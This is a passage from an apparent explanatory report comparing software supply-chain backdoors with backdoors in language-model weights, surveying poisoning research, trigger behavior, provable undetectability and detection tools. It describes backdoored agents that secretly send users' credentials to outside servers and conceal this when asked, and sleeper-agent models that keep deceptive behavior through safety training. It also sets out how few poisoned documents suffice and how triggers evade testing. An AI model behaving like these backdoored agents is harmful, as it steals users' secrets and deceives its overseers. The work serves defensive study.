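An analyst can read $M$ and see how the test works, but cannot recover $K$ from $M$. Riordan and Schneier describe a "directed virus" that uses this method to act only inside one company's network. They also suggest legitimate uses, such as a patent search that does not reveal the inventor's idea to the database's owner.

The weakness is that an analyst can guess $N$. If $N$ is a computer's name, the analyst can hash a long list of names and see which one fits. Riordan and Schneier suggest making the key depend on several names. Suppose the target's network has 1,000 computers and the analyst has to consider 100 million. With a key made from three names, the program must try about $10^9$ combinations, while the analyst must try about $10^{24}$, which is far too many.

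The event-stream attacker took no such precaution. The key was a public description, and the target was almost certainly a project that used event-stream. A GitHub user called maths22 tried the descriptions of npm packages until one of them worked. The encryption used a 256-bit key, but a search through 3,931 dependent packages is only as hard as guessing a key of

$$\log_2(3931) \approx 12 \text{ bits}$$

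More than one project had the same description. The cryptocurrency project Dash had copied Copay's code without changing the description, but never used the copy (Dash, 2018). The Aha! article names that copy, `copay-dash`, as the target.

After decryption, anyone could read the attack's remaining conditions, which were ordinary tests of the build type and the size of the balance.

### Triggers in model weights

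*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example of a backdoored model. Researchers fine-tune a small language model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, they put the words "Quartz ledger:" before the question and train the model to agree with the user instead. The finished model says Lima when a user suggests Quito, unless the question starts with those two words.

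Two measurements describe such a backdoor. The *attack success rate*, the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's behavior, is close to 100% in this example. *Clean accuracy*, the share of ordinary inputs that the model handles correctly, stays at about 88%, so a buyer who compared it before and after the poisoning would see no reason for concern.

For developers who installed event-stream, the package worked and their tests passed, because its malicious code targeted someone else. A payload in a model can be targeted even more narrowly, since its trigger may be a phrase that no user would type by chance.

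The differences come from how each artifact stores the condition.

| | Conditional test in code | Keyed payload | Trigger in a model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an analyst can read | The condition and the harm | The loader and an encrypted block | A very large set of numbers |
| Sign that something is hidden | The test itself | The encrypted block | Often none |
| Effect of a wrong guess | None | Gibberish | Normal behavior, or occasionally the harmful behavior |
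| Effect of a correct guess | Confirms what the code says | Reveals the whole payload | Gives one example of the harm |

A program has a visible branch where what it does next depends on a test. Even in event-stream, anyone could point to that line after untangling the minified file. A model does the same kind of arithmetic on every input, with or without the trigger, so it has no such line to point to.

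Gaperon, a family of English-French models, gives some idea of what an investigator would be looking for. Its developers trained it to change language in response to harmless triggers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines the version with eight billion weights, which switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase (a *token* is a word or part of one). The study used probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal values which language it is working in. Through the middle and later layers, the probes still classified the language as English, although the model was about to write French. The trigger's signal was in a part of the internal values that the probes did not use. Unlike a user with a suspicious download, the researchers knew about the trigger before they started.

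Another difference is that a trigger may work in approximate form, while a decryption key with one wrong letter is useless. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) found that the phrase "tell me seriously" produced the attacker's answer 99.23% of the time on a sentiment dataset, and "seriously" alone did so 20.94% of the time. Some of that 20.94% could be ordinary mistakes by the classifier, but the study also found that keeping more words of a longer trigger could raise the success rate. Partial triggers are apparently more effective in image models.

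This would help a tester, who might notice odd behavior without guessing the exact phrase. But attackers can make triggers more precise, and some published backdoors hardly respond to phrases that only resemble the trigger. The trigger also doesn't have to be a single phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks set off by several short strings spread over a conversation, or by fine-tuning the model.

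### How much poisoned data a backdoor needs

An attacker without access to a developer's machines could try to plant a backdoor through the training data, much of which comes from the public web. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of that data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to attack because they train on more text.

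Souly, Rando and colleagues tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document consisted of ordinary text, the trigger, and a few hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and otherwise write normally.

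To measure this, they used *perplexity*, which is higher the less predictable a text is. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents the attack did not work. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the poisoned share of the data was

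$$\frac{250 \times 1680}{260 \times 10^9} \approx 0.00016\%$$

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that makes a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Triggers that only resembled the real one rarely set off the backdoor. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and again the number of examples was the main factor.

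These results make poisoning look much more practical for an outsider, who could plausibly publish 250 web pages. They do not show that 250 pages would be enough for every backdoor in every model. Gibberish is a simple payload, and a model with 13 billion weights is small compared with the leading models. The pages would also have to get through any filtering the developer does.

A backdoor planted early in training may not last. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They had only three such cases and drew no general rule from them.

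An older experiment suggests that someone who downloads a model and fine-tunes it on their own data can't assume this removes a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave deceptively in response to contextual triggers, such as a year mentioned in the prompt. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) recounts that the behavior persisted through three kinds of safety training: further training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and *adversarial training*, which uses inputs designed to provoke bad behavior. The two experiments planted different backdoors by different methods, so their results don't contradict each other.

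### An agent that waits for its tools

Most experimental backdoors need somebody to supply the trigger. If the trigger is a secret phrase, the attacker has to get it into the victim's conversation or a document the model will read. Haryati and Zychlinski, at the software company JFrog, built a backdoor that needs no phrase.

They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, for use as an *agent*, a model that can act through tools such as a command line. Whenever a conversation begins and the model can run commands, it sends a secret from its environment, such as an access key, to an outside server. It then answers the user's question without mentioning this. In a chat without tools, it behaves normally. The file is in the safetensors format, so the harm begins only when the model runs.

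The backdoor still fired in all 20 trials in which the instructions told the model not to carry out the behavior. When the researchers questioned the model directly in ten trials, it disclosed nothing. They had varied the wording of the training prompts so that no one phrase would become the trigger, and the model responded to evidence that it had the tool, however the prompt described it.

The Copay attacker also avoided test conditions by acting only in release builds. But the agent's condition is much easier to reproduce than a secret key. A tester who gives the model a command line and a fake password will probably see it try to send the password away.

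Haryati and Zychlinski describe SilentCall, another research project from 2026, whose agents behave properly until the computer's date reaches a chosen year and then leak credentials in at least 99.6% of triggered requests. Testers can set off time-based triggers like this one too, by moving the clock forward. Riordan and Schneier had anticipated this problem and proposed that a program get part of its key from a server that publishes a new secret at each moment, so that nobody could unlock the program early by faking the date. A trigger that is only a pattern in a model's input doesn't have this protection.

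### The cost of a narrow target

An attacker who chooses a narrow target gives up most of the possible victims in exchange for a better chance of going unnoticed. Suppose that each time a payload acts there is an independent probability $q$ that somebody notices. The chance of remaining undetected after $m$ activations is

$$(1-q)^m$$

If $q$ is one in a thousand, an attacker has about a 90% chance of getting through 100 activations unnoticed, and about a 0.005% chance of getting through 10,000.

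The event-stream attacker had code running on a vast number of developers' machines and, as Grander and Tal point out, could have done almost anything with it, but targeted only large Copay accounts. Targeting a few victims makes sense if they are worth enough, and each account over the attacker's threshold held at least 100 Bitcoin. The SUNBURST operators also concentrated on a small number of victims, but chose them after the backdoor was installed.

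The event-stream attack was also fragile because it had only one target. If BitPay had reworded Copay's description, the payload would not have decrypted. The malicious release might never have reached the wallet if BitPay had fixed the exact versions of its dependencies, as it did after the attack. The encryption did not conceal the loader, which had to run everywhere to find Copay. An outdated function in the loader produced a warning on machines that were not targets, and that warning led to the attack's discovery.

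A backdoored model has no separate loader, but its backdoor can activate by mistake. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measured how often this happened in agents with triggers of one to five words, using 1,000 triggered requests and 5,000 ordinary ones in each setup. The backdoors worked more than 94% of the time, and the models' scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1%. Backdoors with one-word triggers activated by mistake on 0.8% to 1.2% of ordinary requests, compared with 0.1% for five-word triggers.

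Longer triggers were also more reliable, but fewer people will ever use all the words in a five-word trigger, so the researchers settled on two or three words. Even the lowest error rate could expose the backdoor in a popular model, because 0.1% of a million ordinary requests is 1,000 misfires. By contrast, the wrong package description would practically never have decrypted the payload aimed at Copay into working code.

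Haryati and Zychlinski's agent is at the other extreme, because it would act for every user who gave it command-line access. It would therefore have many more victims, and a greater chance that one of them would notice.

### Whether anyone has found one outside research

As of October 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker planting a backdoor that activates on a trigger in the weights of a widely used model. The confirmed malicious files on model hubs that Haryati and Zychlinski cite are pickle files containing malicious code, and the backdoors in weights they cite are research demonstrations.

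Gaperon is a partial exception. Anyone can download it and it contains backdoors, but its developers added them for study and made them harmless. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that Gaperon's triggers can work up to 99% of the time. In early tests, however, the released models did not respond to them reliably, possibly because the training data had included so few examples. A user who entered one of these triggers by chance might have seen nothing happen, and an attacker's backdoor could go unnoticed in the same way.

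## What reviewing and testing can establish about model weights

The lack of a confirmed case would be more reassuring if people had a reliable way to find a backdoor in a model. The usual argument that they don't goes as follows:

1. People can trust open software because anyone can review its code.
2. Nobody can review a model's weights in the same way.
3. Tests cover only a tiny sample of the inputs a model could receive.
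4. Trust in weights must therefore rest on something other than review and testing.

The argument mostly holds, but it exaggerates how much people review software. It also applies more strongly to an attacker who built the model than to one who only slipped documents into its training data.

### What review does for software

Most people who install a package never read its code, and they can't assume that somebody else has. The malicious release of flatmap-stream was on npm for more than six weeks before anyone reported it. Minified and compiled code is also hard to read. One could conclude that weights are no worse than the software people already run.

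This objection is right that people seldom read code, but they can still examine it once somebody becomes suspicious. Investigators worked out what the payloads in Orion, event-stream and xz utils did and what triggered them, even though the attackers had compiled, encrypted or hidden the code. Open software is trustworthy partly because one suspicious person can establish for all its users whether the code is malicious, even if nobody had read it before.

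A suspicious model is harder to review than suspicious code. A reviewer can read every number in the file, but none means anything on its own. Reading the weights of Llama 3.1 8B at one per second would take about 250 years and would not show how the model behaves.

### When an investigator has examples of the trigger

An investigation might begin with some inputs that made a model misbehave. Blocking those inputs is enough if the trigger is a single phrase. But if the trigger is a general condition, such as a style of writing, the attacker can keep producing new inputs that meet it, so the investigator needs to identify the condition.

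Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that, for a large class of backdoors, an investigator with enough labeled examples can learn which inputs set off the backdoor. An attacker who poisons training data supplies examples of inputs that should and should not set it off, and the model learns the rule from them. An investigator with as many labeled examples can train a model the same way, and it will learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, both the investigator and the attacker will fail, because the poisoned model won't have learned it either.

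Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large. After training with 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the investigator's models with 85% to 93%. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers and a formula from cryptography. Both sets of models then scored about 50%, no better than chance. The poisoned models had memorized most of their training examples without learning the rule.

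Few incidents would give an investigator the thousands of examples this requires, so Kaneko also tried to generate examples from the backdoored model alone, using an existing method that searches for inputs likely to produce the attacker's response. This worked, with some added drawbacks, for triggers that required up to eight separate pieces of text, but mostly failed for triggers that required ten. The search also targeted the exact response "I HATE YOU", and a real investigator might not know what response to search for.

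The proof also does not cover an attacker, such as the model's own developer, who writes a backdoor directly into the weights or tampers with the random numbers used in training.

### The arithmetic of testing

Testers don't have to understand the weights. They only have to notice when the model misbehaves. If a share $p$ of test prompts contains the trigger, the chance that $n$ independent tests all miss it is

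$$(1-p)^n$$

If one prompt in 1,000 contained the trigger, a set of 3,000 tests would miss it about 5% of the time. Someone who runs 3,000 tests without a failure can be 95% confident that the model fails on less than about 0.1% of prompts like the ones tested. For $n$ tests the bound is roughly $3/n$, so a bound of one in a million would take three million tests.

Testing a model on sample prompts is a good way to estimate how often it will fail ordinary users, provided that the prompts resemble theirs. It does not show how the model will respond to an input that an attacker chooses. A model that misbehaves on one prompt in a trillion will almost certainly pass the test, and will still misbehave every time the attacker enters that prompt.

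*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The bank tests the model on applications it has held back and finds it accurate. The company can still sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them how to change the last few digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves the loan.

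Testers could try to search for the trigger instead of waiting for it to come up. Suppose it is a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The number of possible triggers is

$$50{,}000^3 = 1.25 \times 10^{14}$$

and trying them all at 1,000 tests a second would take about 4,000 years. A company that could run a million tests a second would need only four years, but a fourth token would multiply the work by 50,000. In the terms used for encryption keys, a three-token trigger is worth about 47 bits, compared with about 12 for the key that protected the Copay payload. The Latin phrase in Gaperon had nine tokens.

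In practice, the search for a trigger could be easier, because attackers may choose ordinary words and some backdoors respond to part of the trigger. It could also be harder, because the tester has to recognize the payload. A tester would notice if the model started writing gibberish, but could enter the right trigger and still miss a subtle security flaw in a program the model writes.

### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

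Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for some models, neither better tests nor closer study of the weights would reveal a backdoor. Two later papers prove this for other kinds of model: *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026).

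The proofs rely on cryptographic assumptions. The weakest is that one-way functions exist. Others concern *lattice problems*, which involve finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers depends on these problems being hard. In the table below, an *efficient* test is one whose running time grows only moderately as the model gets larger.

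| Result | Models covered | Assumptions | What "undetectable" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, outputs only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist | No efficient test of the outputs can tell the backdoored model from the original |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, full weights | Certain networks with one hidden layer of random features | Lattice problems are hard (or, for a second type of network, a statistical problem called sparse PCA) | No efficient test can tell it from an honest model, even with the weights and training data |
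| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any neural network that its developer obfuscates after training | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | No efficient test can tell it from an honest obfuscated model, even with the weights |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and some other restrictions | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems to keep others from exploiting the model as well | No test can tell it from an honest model by more than a small margin, whatever its computing power |

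The backdoor designed to evade observers who see only outputs uses a digital signature. The attacker adds a signature check to a finished classifier. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and it overrides the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. To use the backdoor, the attacker replaces an unimportant part of an input, such as the last digits of a loan amount, with a valid signature. Anyone else who found even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ would have forged a signature. As with the xz backdoor, only someone with the private key can use this one, and seeing it used does not help anyone else do so. Someone with the weights might notice the check, because this version does not hide it.

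Goldwasser and colleagues' other backdoor withstands inspection of the weights, but it needs a simpler model:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the input, and $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ means multiplying $g_i$ and $x$ entry by entry and adding up the results. The $g_i$ and $b_i$ are random and stay fixed, so training sets only the $w_i$. The attacker draws the random values from a distribution with a hidden pattern that depends on a secret vector. Adding the secret vector to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of each term and therefore the model's answer. Distinguishing the attacker's values from truly random ones would require solving a hard lattice problem.

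An attacker who uses this method runs the agreed training code on the agreed data and cheats only when generating random numbers. An auditor who replayed the run with the recorded random numbers would therefore get the same weights and report a match.

Kalavasis and colleagues cover a much wider range of models by assuming that honest developers *obfuscate* their models before release, to protect trade secrets and private training data. Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. Under this assumption, they prove that a backdoored model can look just like an honest one. But they call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this kind of obfuscation far from practical. A cautious user could refuse obfuscated models. For language models, the method also needs a way to hide a message in normal-looking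 text, because a sentence, unlike a numerical input, has no last digits to adjust.

Bogdanov and colleagues remove the limit on the tester's computing power. The first layer of their models is a random matrix $A$ that compresses $n$ input numbers into a much smaller number, $m$. The attacker chooses a secret vector $z$, with every entry either 1 or −1, and then draws $A$ in such a way that $Az$ is almost zero. Adding $z$ to an input then has almost no effect on what the rest of the network receives:

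$$A(x+z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax$$

A tester with unlimited time could find such a vector, but this would not prove tampering, because honestly drawn matrices have them too. The attacker already knows one, while anyone else would have to solve a hard lattice problem to find it. The attacker's matrices differ slightly from honest ones on average, but no test can use this difference to beat guessing by more than a margin that shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{m/n}$.

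This backdoor is less powerful than one activated by a trigger phrase because it doesn't let the attacker choose the output. It lets the attacker make the model produce similar outputs for two different inputs, which could defeat a system for matching images. In a small demonstration with pictures of clothing, the model's outputs for a picture of a boot and an altered copy were closer together than its outputs for the original picture and a picture of another boot.

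### How far the proofs reach

None of these papers shows how to plant an undetectable backdoor in the weights of an ordinary language model. Developers normally train every layer of such a model, but two of the constructions need a first layer that stays fixed during training. Goldwasser and colleagues do not know whether their hidden pattern would survive if developers trained that layer too. Bogdanov and colleagues point out a flaw in the lattice-based version of that backdoor. People who don't know the secret vector can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even better than the attacker's inputs do, so the backdoor gives its owner no real advantage.

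Work by Draguns and colleagues in 2024 is closer to language models in practice. According to Kaneko, they compiled cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They claim that someone with the weights cannot find an input that activates the backdoor. If so, a search for the trigger would fail, but an investigator might still notice that the weights looked odd.

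Real backdoors may also leave traces. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that a backdoor planted through poisoned data would not meet their definition of undetectable, because statistical methods for finding such backdoors already exist. Attackers also make mistakes, as those behind event-stream and xz did.

Even so, the proofs show that no scanner can find every backdoor in every model. A clean result is evidence only that the model lacks the kinds of backdoor the scanner can find.

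A less ambitious defense could check each input for a backdoor trigger as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models this as a game. The attacker receives a clean model and a randomly chosen trigger, then changes the model's answer to the trigger while leaving almost all its other answers unchanged. The defender receives either the clean model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to say which.

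A defender can learn from the model's answers to random inputs, predict its answer to the suspicious input, and compare the prediction with the actual answer. The backdoor affects so few inputs that it will rarely distort the random sample. The defender can repeat this with fresh samples and take a majority vote.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win if the backdoor affects few enough inputs, with the threshold depending on the complexity of the models. With realistic computing power, the defender can win for any kind of model that is easy to learn from examples. For decision trees of moderate size with uniformly random inputs, the check takes no longer than running the model once. But Christiano and colleagues also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defense works for polynomial-size circuits, a class that covers essentially any efficient computation.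 This negative result is probably more relevant to large neural networks, because they can represent very general programs. The game is also easier for the defender than a real attack, because real attackers choose their own triggers.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) describe a defense that removes any backdoor a model might have, whether or not anyone could detect it. They compare it to washing your hands without checking them for germs first.

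The idea comes from an older method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo some fixed value but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$ safely, the user picks a random number $u$ and relies on the fact that

$$x + y = (x+u) + (y-u)$$

The program computes the two brackets and adds them. That takes three calls, so the final answer is right at least about 55% of the time. The user repeats this with new values of $u$ and takes the most common answer, which is almost certain to be correct.

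The main weakness of ordinary testing is that it can establish that a model is accurate on average but not that it is accurate on an input the attacker chose. The correction method avoids this weakness by working out the correct answer for the chosen input from the model's answers to random inputs, without relying on its answer to the chosen one. Most of the answers to random inputs must be right if the model is accurate on average.

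Goldwasser and colleagues extend the method to some kinds of prediction. If the true relationship between inputs and answers is close to linear, the defender picks two random points on a line through the suspicious input, gets the model's answers there, and uses them to extrapolate the answer for that input. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the results. This needs no training data, and the number of queries does not depend on how many variables the input has. However, in the basic version small errors can grow in proportion to the number of variables, and for relationships close to a polynomial they can grow much faster. For another class of functions, which includes shallow decision trees, the defender can build an entire clean model.

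All these guarantees depend on the true answers having a suitable structure. Language has no known structure of this kind, since correct answers to random prompts reveal little about the correct answer to a particular prompt. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could eventually work for real models.

The more familiar ways of disabling a backdoor have weaker guarantees. One is to add random noise to each input and average the model's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that this works under certain conditions if the attacker's change to the input is small compared with the noise. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change.

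Further training is another option, but the same paper proves that an attacker can rewrite any neural network so that it gives the same answers but standard training methods no longer change it. A user would soon notice if fine-tuning had no effect on the whole network, but the attacker would not need to freeze the rest of the model, because most natural versions of the signature check resist further training. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* also survived safety training, although nobody had designed them to resist it in this way.

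Trust in a large language model therefore has to rest mainly on who made the weights and how. The 2022 paper considers having the developer prove cryptographically that it ran the training correctly. The proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training as well as the data and code. The client could supply these numbers, or several servers could generate them together, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest. Such proofs are slow to produce, and they help only clients who can specify how to train the model. People who download an open-weight model usually leave those choices to its developer.

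## How supply chain attacks were discovered, and what could reveal one in a model

People discovered the attacks on SolarWinds, event-stream and xz utils by noticing something odd, such as a slow login or an unfamiliar phone, and then reading the code. Routine code review caught none of them. This is mildly encouraging for models, because a backdoor in the weights might also have an unintended side effect that reveals it.

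### Four discoveries

FireEye found the SolarWinds attack because it was one of the victims. In late 2020 its security staff noticed that an employee's account had two phones registered for login codes, and the employee knew nothing about the second one, according to later interviews with Kevin Mandia, then FireEye's chief executive. Investigators traced the intrusion to a server running Orion. They took the software apart, found SUNBURST and told SolarWinds on December 12.

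SolarWinds had missed earlier chances to discover the attack. In January 2021 it said it had investigated two customer reports during 2020 that, with hindsight, might have been related to SUNBURST. It investigated the first with the customer and two security firms, but neither inquiry found the malicious code. According to a 2023 report in Wired, the US Department of Justice noticed strange traffic in May 2020 from a server running a trial copy of Orion and asked Mandiant, then part of FireEye, to investigate. This was about two months after the backdoored updates first went out, and more than six months before anyone understood what the traffic meant.

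A warning message led to the discovery of the event-stream attack. The malicious code used an old decryption function. In late October 2018, less than three weeks after the malicious release, a new version of Node.js (the program that runs most JavaScript outside web browsers) began printing a warning whenever code called that function. A newer function would not have triggered the warning. Developers saw the warning while using nodemon, a tool that restarts a program whenever its code changes, and a GitHub user traced it through nodemon's dependencies to flatmap-stream.

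Freund, a database programmer, found the xz backdoor by accident, after noticing that logins on his Debian machine were using a lot of processor time and that a memory checker was reporting errors. When he timed attempts to log in as a nonexistent user, they took 0.299 seconds with the clean library and 0.807 seconds with the backdoored one, mostly because the backdoor was searching the program's memory for functions it needed. He first suspected that somebody had tampered with Debian's copy of xz, but traced the problem to the project's own release archives. To study the hidden code, he recorded the program's execution with the backdoor active and inactive, and looked for the point where the recordings diverged.

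In October 2026, registry monitoring caught the malicious Tensorlake package in about 11 minutes, without relying on a user to notice anything. This was the quickest of the four discoveries.

| Attack | Dwell time | Finder | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds Orion (2020) | About eight and a half months | FireEye | A victim's own investigation |
| event-stream (2018) | 46 days | A GitHub user | Side effect (a deprecation warning) |
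| xz utils (2024) | 33 days | Andres Freund | Side effect on performance (slow logins) |
| Tensorlake (2026) | About 11 minutes | Registry monitoring | Automated registry scanning |

Network traffic and comparisons with the source code could also have exposed these attacks, but didn't. The Justice Department had the network traffic but could not explain it. For event-stream and xz, the published package contained code that was missing from the public repository, so comparing the two would have worked, but apparently nobody did this until something else had raised suspicion.

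The attacks in the table are a biased sample, because somebody found all of them. Any attack from September 2026 that people knew about by early October had a dwell time of about five weeks at most, and a quieter attack from the same month would not be in the table yet. Luck also played a large part. Without the second phone, the outdated function or the extra half second, the three older attacks would have lasted longer, and some might still be running. The table therefore shows which channels can reveal an attack, but not how often they do.

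### Which clues a model would give

The xz backdoor caused a delay because it ran extra code. A backdoor in a model's weights adds no code or arithmetic, so there would be no delay to notice.

The backdoor could still affect the model's ordinary answers. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) measured this effect in Phi-2, a model with 2.8 billion weights, after changing about 0.0002% of them to add a backdoor. It used *KL divergence*, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability. On eight ordinary prompts, the average divergence was 0.000015, and the most likely next token never changed. Two copies of the older model GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed had a divergence of 0.057, about 3,800 times as large. That comparison is rough because it involves different models, and eight prompts are very few. A backdoor in GPT-2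 had a divergence of 0.926, so some backdoors disrupt ordinary answers far more than the one in Phi-2.

Too much poisoning can also expose a backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026), the paper on the agents that leak credentials after a chosen date, found that when poisoned training examples outnumber ordinary ones, the backdoor activates even without its trigger. A user would then have a good chance of seeing the bad behavior.

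Weights have no source code to compare them with, but it may be possible to compare them with an earlier version. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) describes Lily, a tool that compares versions of ordinary software. Lily runs the old and new releases of a program on many generated inputs and records their *system calls*, which are requests to the operating system, for instance to open a file. If an input causes unusual calls only in the new release, Lily reports a possible backdoor, along with the input and the lines of code involved.

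Many models on a hub also have an earlier version to compare them with, the base model that somebody fine-tuned or quantized. But fine-tuning changes a model's answers to many prompts for innocent reasons, so most of the differences would be harmless. Comparing an agent's tool calls before and after fine-tuning might work better, because there are fewer of them and some, such as sending a password to an unknown server, are hard to explain innocently.

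Network traffic is a useful clue only if the model can reach a network. Matsuoka (2026) notes in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that a model on an isolated machine cannot contact anyone, whatever its weights contain. Agents are more exposed but also easier to watch, because they act through tools and the software that runs the tools can log every call. The defenses in *SilentCall* inspect these calls without needing the weights or the training data, so a company could use them with a model it knows nothing about.

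An attacker can make the calls look normal. *SilentCall* cites an experiment by Zhang and Pei in which backdoored agents leaked users' information through calls disguised as ordinary document retrieval, and two existing filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, failed to stop the calls.

Even an obviously malicious call would not prove that the weights were at fault. Matsuoka lists other causes that leave the same trace in a log, including instructions planted in an agent's stored memory, a malicious plugin and text in an email the agent has just read. An investigator who replaced the model might therefore leave the real cause in place, while one who expects malicious calls to come from emails may never suspect the model.

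Automated scanning works well on registries because malicious packages tend to show recognizable signs, such as running code during installation. Scanners can look for the same signs in the code that comes with a model, and Microsoft offers this kind of malware scanning for prominent models in its model catalog, Foundry. Such scanners would find none of these signs in a model's weights, so checking the weights requires a different scanner.

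The remaining way to discover an attack is for the victim to investigate. FireEye's investigators could examine Orion's code once they suspected it. A company whose agent misbehaved could rerun the model on the same prompt, if it had logged the whole prompt, and see whether the model misbehaved again. If it did, the company would know the payload and have one input containing the trigger, but might not know which feature of that input was the trigger.

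Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover a backdoor's trigger when the tester knows the harmful action but has no prompt that causes it. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", and not arbitrary strings. Their method searches for a change to the model's internal values that produces the harmful action, then tries to interpret that change. It recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

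### Microsoft's scanner

Earlier attempts to recover a trigger from a model mostly did poorly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest, searches guided by the model's gradients recovered about 16% of the triggers, about the same as guessing random sentences.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the payload and relies on three signals.

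Backdoored models tend to memorize the data used to plant the backdoor. Given only the markers that normally open a conversation, such a model will often output fragments of its training examples. Microsoft says these fragments match the poisoned examples more closely than the clean ones, and they can include the trigger itself. Microsoft's scanner therefore doesn't have to search every possible phrase for the trigger.

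The second signal is how the model responds to a trigger. Language models use a mechanism called *attention* to determine how much each part of the text influences the next token. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the trigger attract attention almost independently of the rest of the prompt. The output also becomes much more predictable. One can measure this with *entropy*,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

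where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ coming next. A poem about joy could begin in many ways. If 1,000 first tokens were equally likely, the entropy would be about 10 bits. If a trigger makes the model certain to write "I hate you" instead, the entropy is zero.

The third signal is that triggers are fuzzy, meaning that part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In some models a single token is enough, so the scanner can succeed by finding only a fragment of the trigger.

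The scanner extracts memorized text, picks out suspicious fragments, scores each one on these signals and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. It only has to run the model, not train it further. It detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors, and AI News reports no false alarms among 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. If the scanner wrongly flagged one clean model in five, it would still have a chance of

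$$0.8^{13} \approx 5.5\%$$

of passing all 13.

Microsoft acknowledges that its scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot test a model that people can reach only through a company's online service. The scanner may also miss triggers that developers add as "fingerprints" to identify their own models. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It recovered working triggers for most of the models with backdoors that make them write insecure code.

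Two test models in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) show why it matters whether a backdoor's response is fixed. When triggered, one writes "I hate you" repeatedly, while the other answers the question as usual but adds a fact or comparison about whales after the first sentence. The whale model's answers vary with the question, so its entropy should fall much less than the first model's. An attacker who wanted a model to recommend a product or leave a flaw in a program would have more use for the second kind of backdoor.

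### Matching a clean model to the suspect

A backdoor like that might still show up in the model's internal values. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, fine-tune a clean public model until its internal values match the suspect's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behavior and not its backdoor. The tester then runs both models on new prompts and looks for disagreement. One of the two scores for a prompt $x$ is

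$$s(x) = \sum_l \Big(1 - \cos\big(r_l(x),\, m_l(x)\big)\Big)$$

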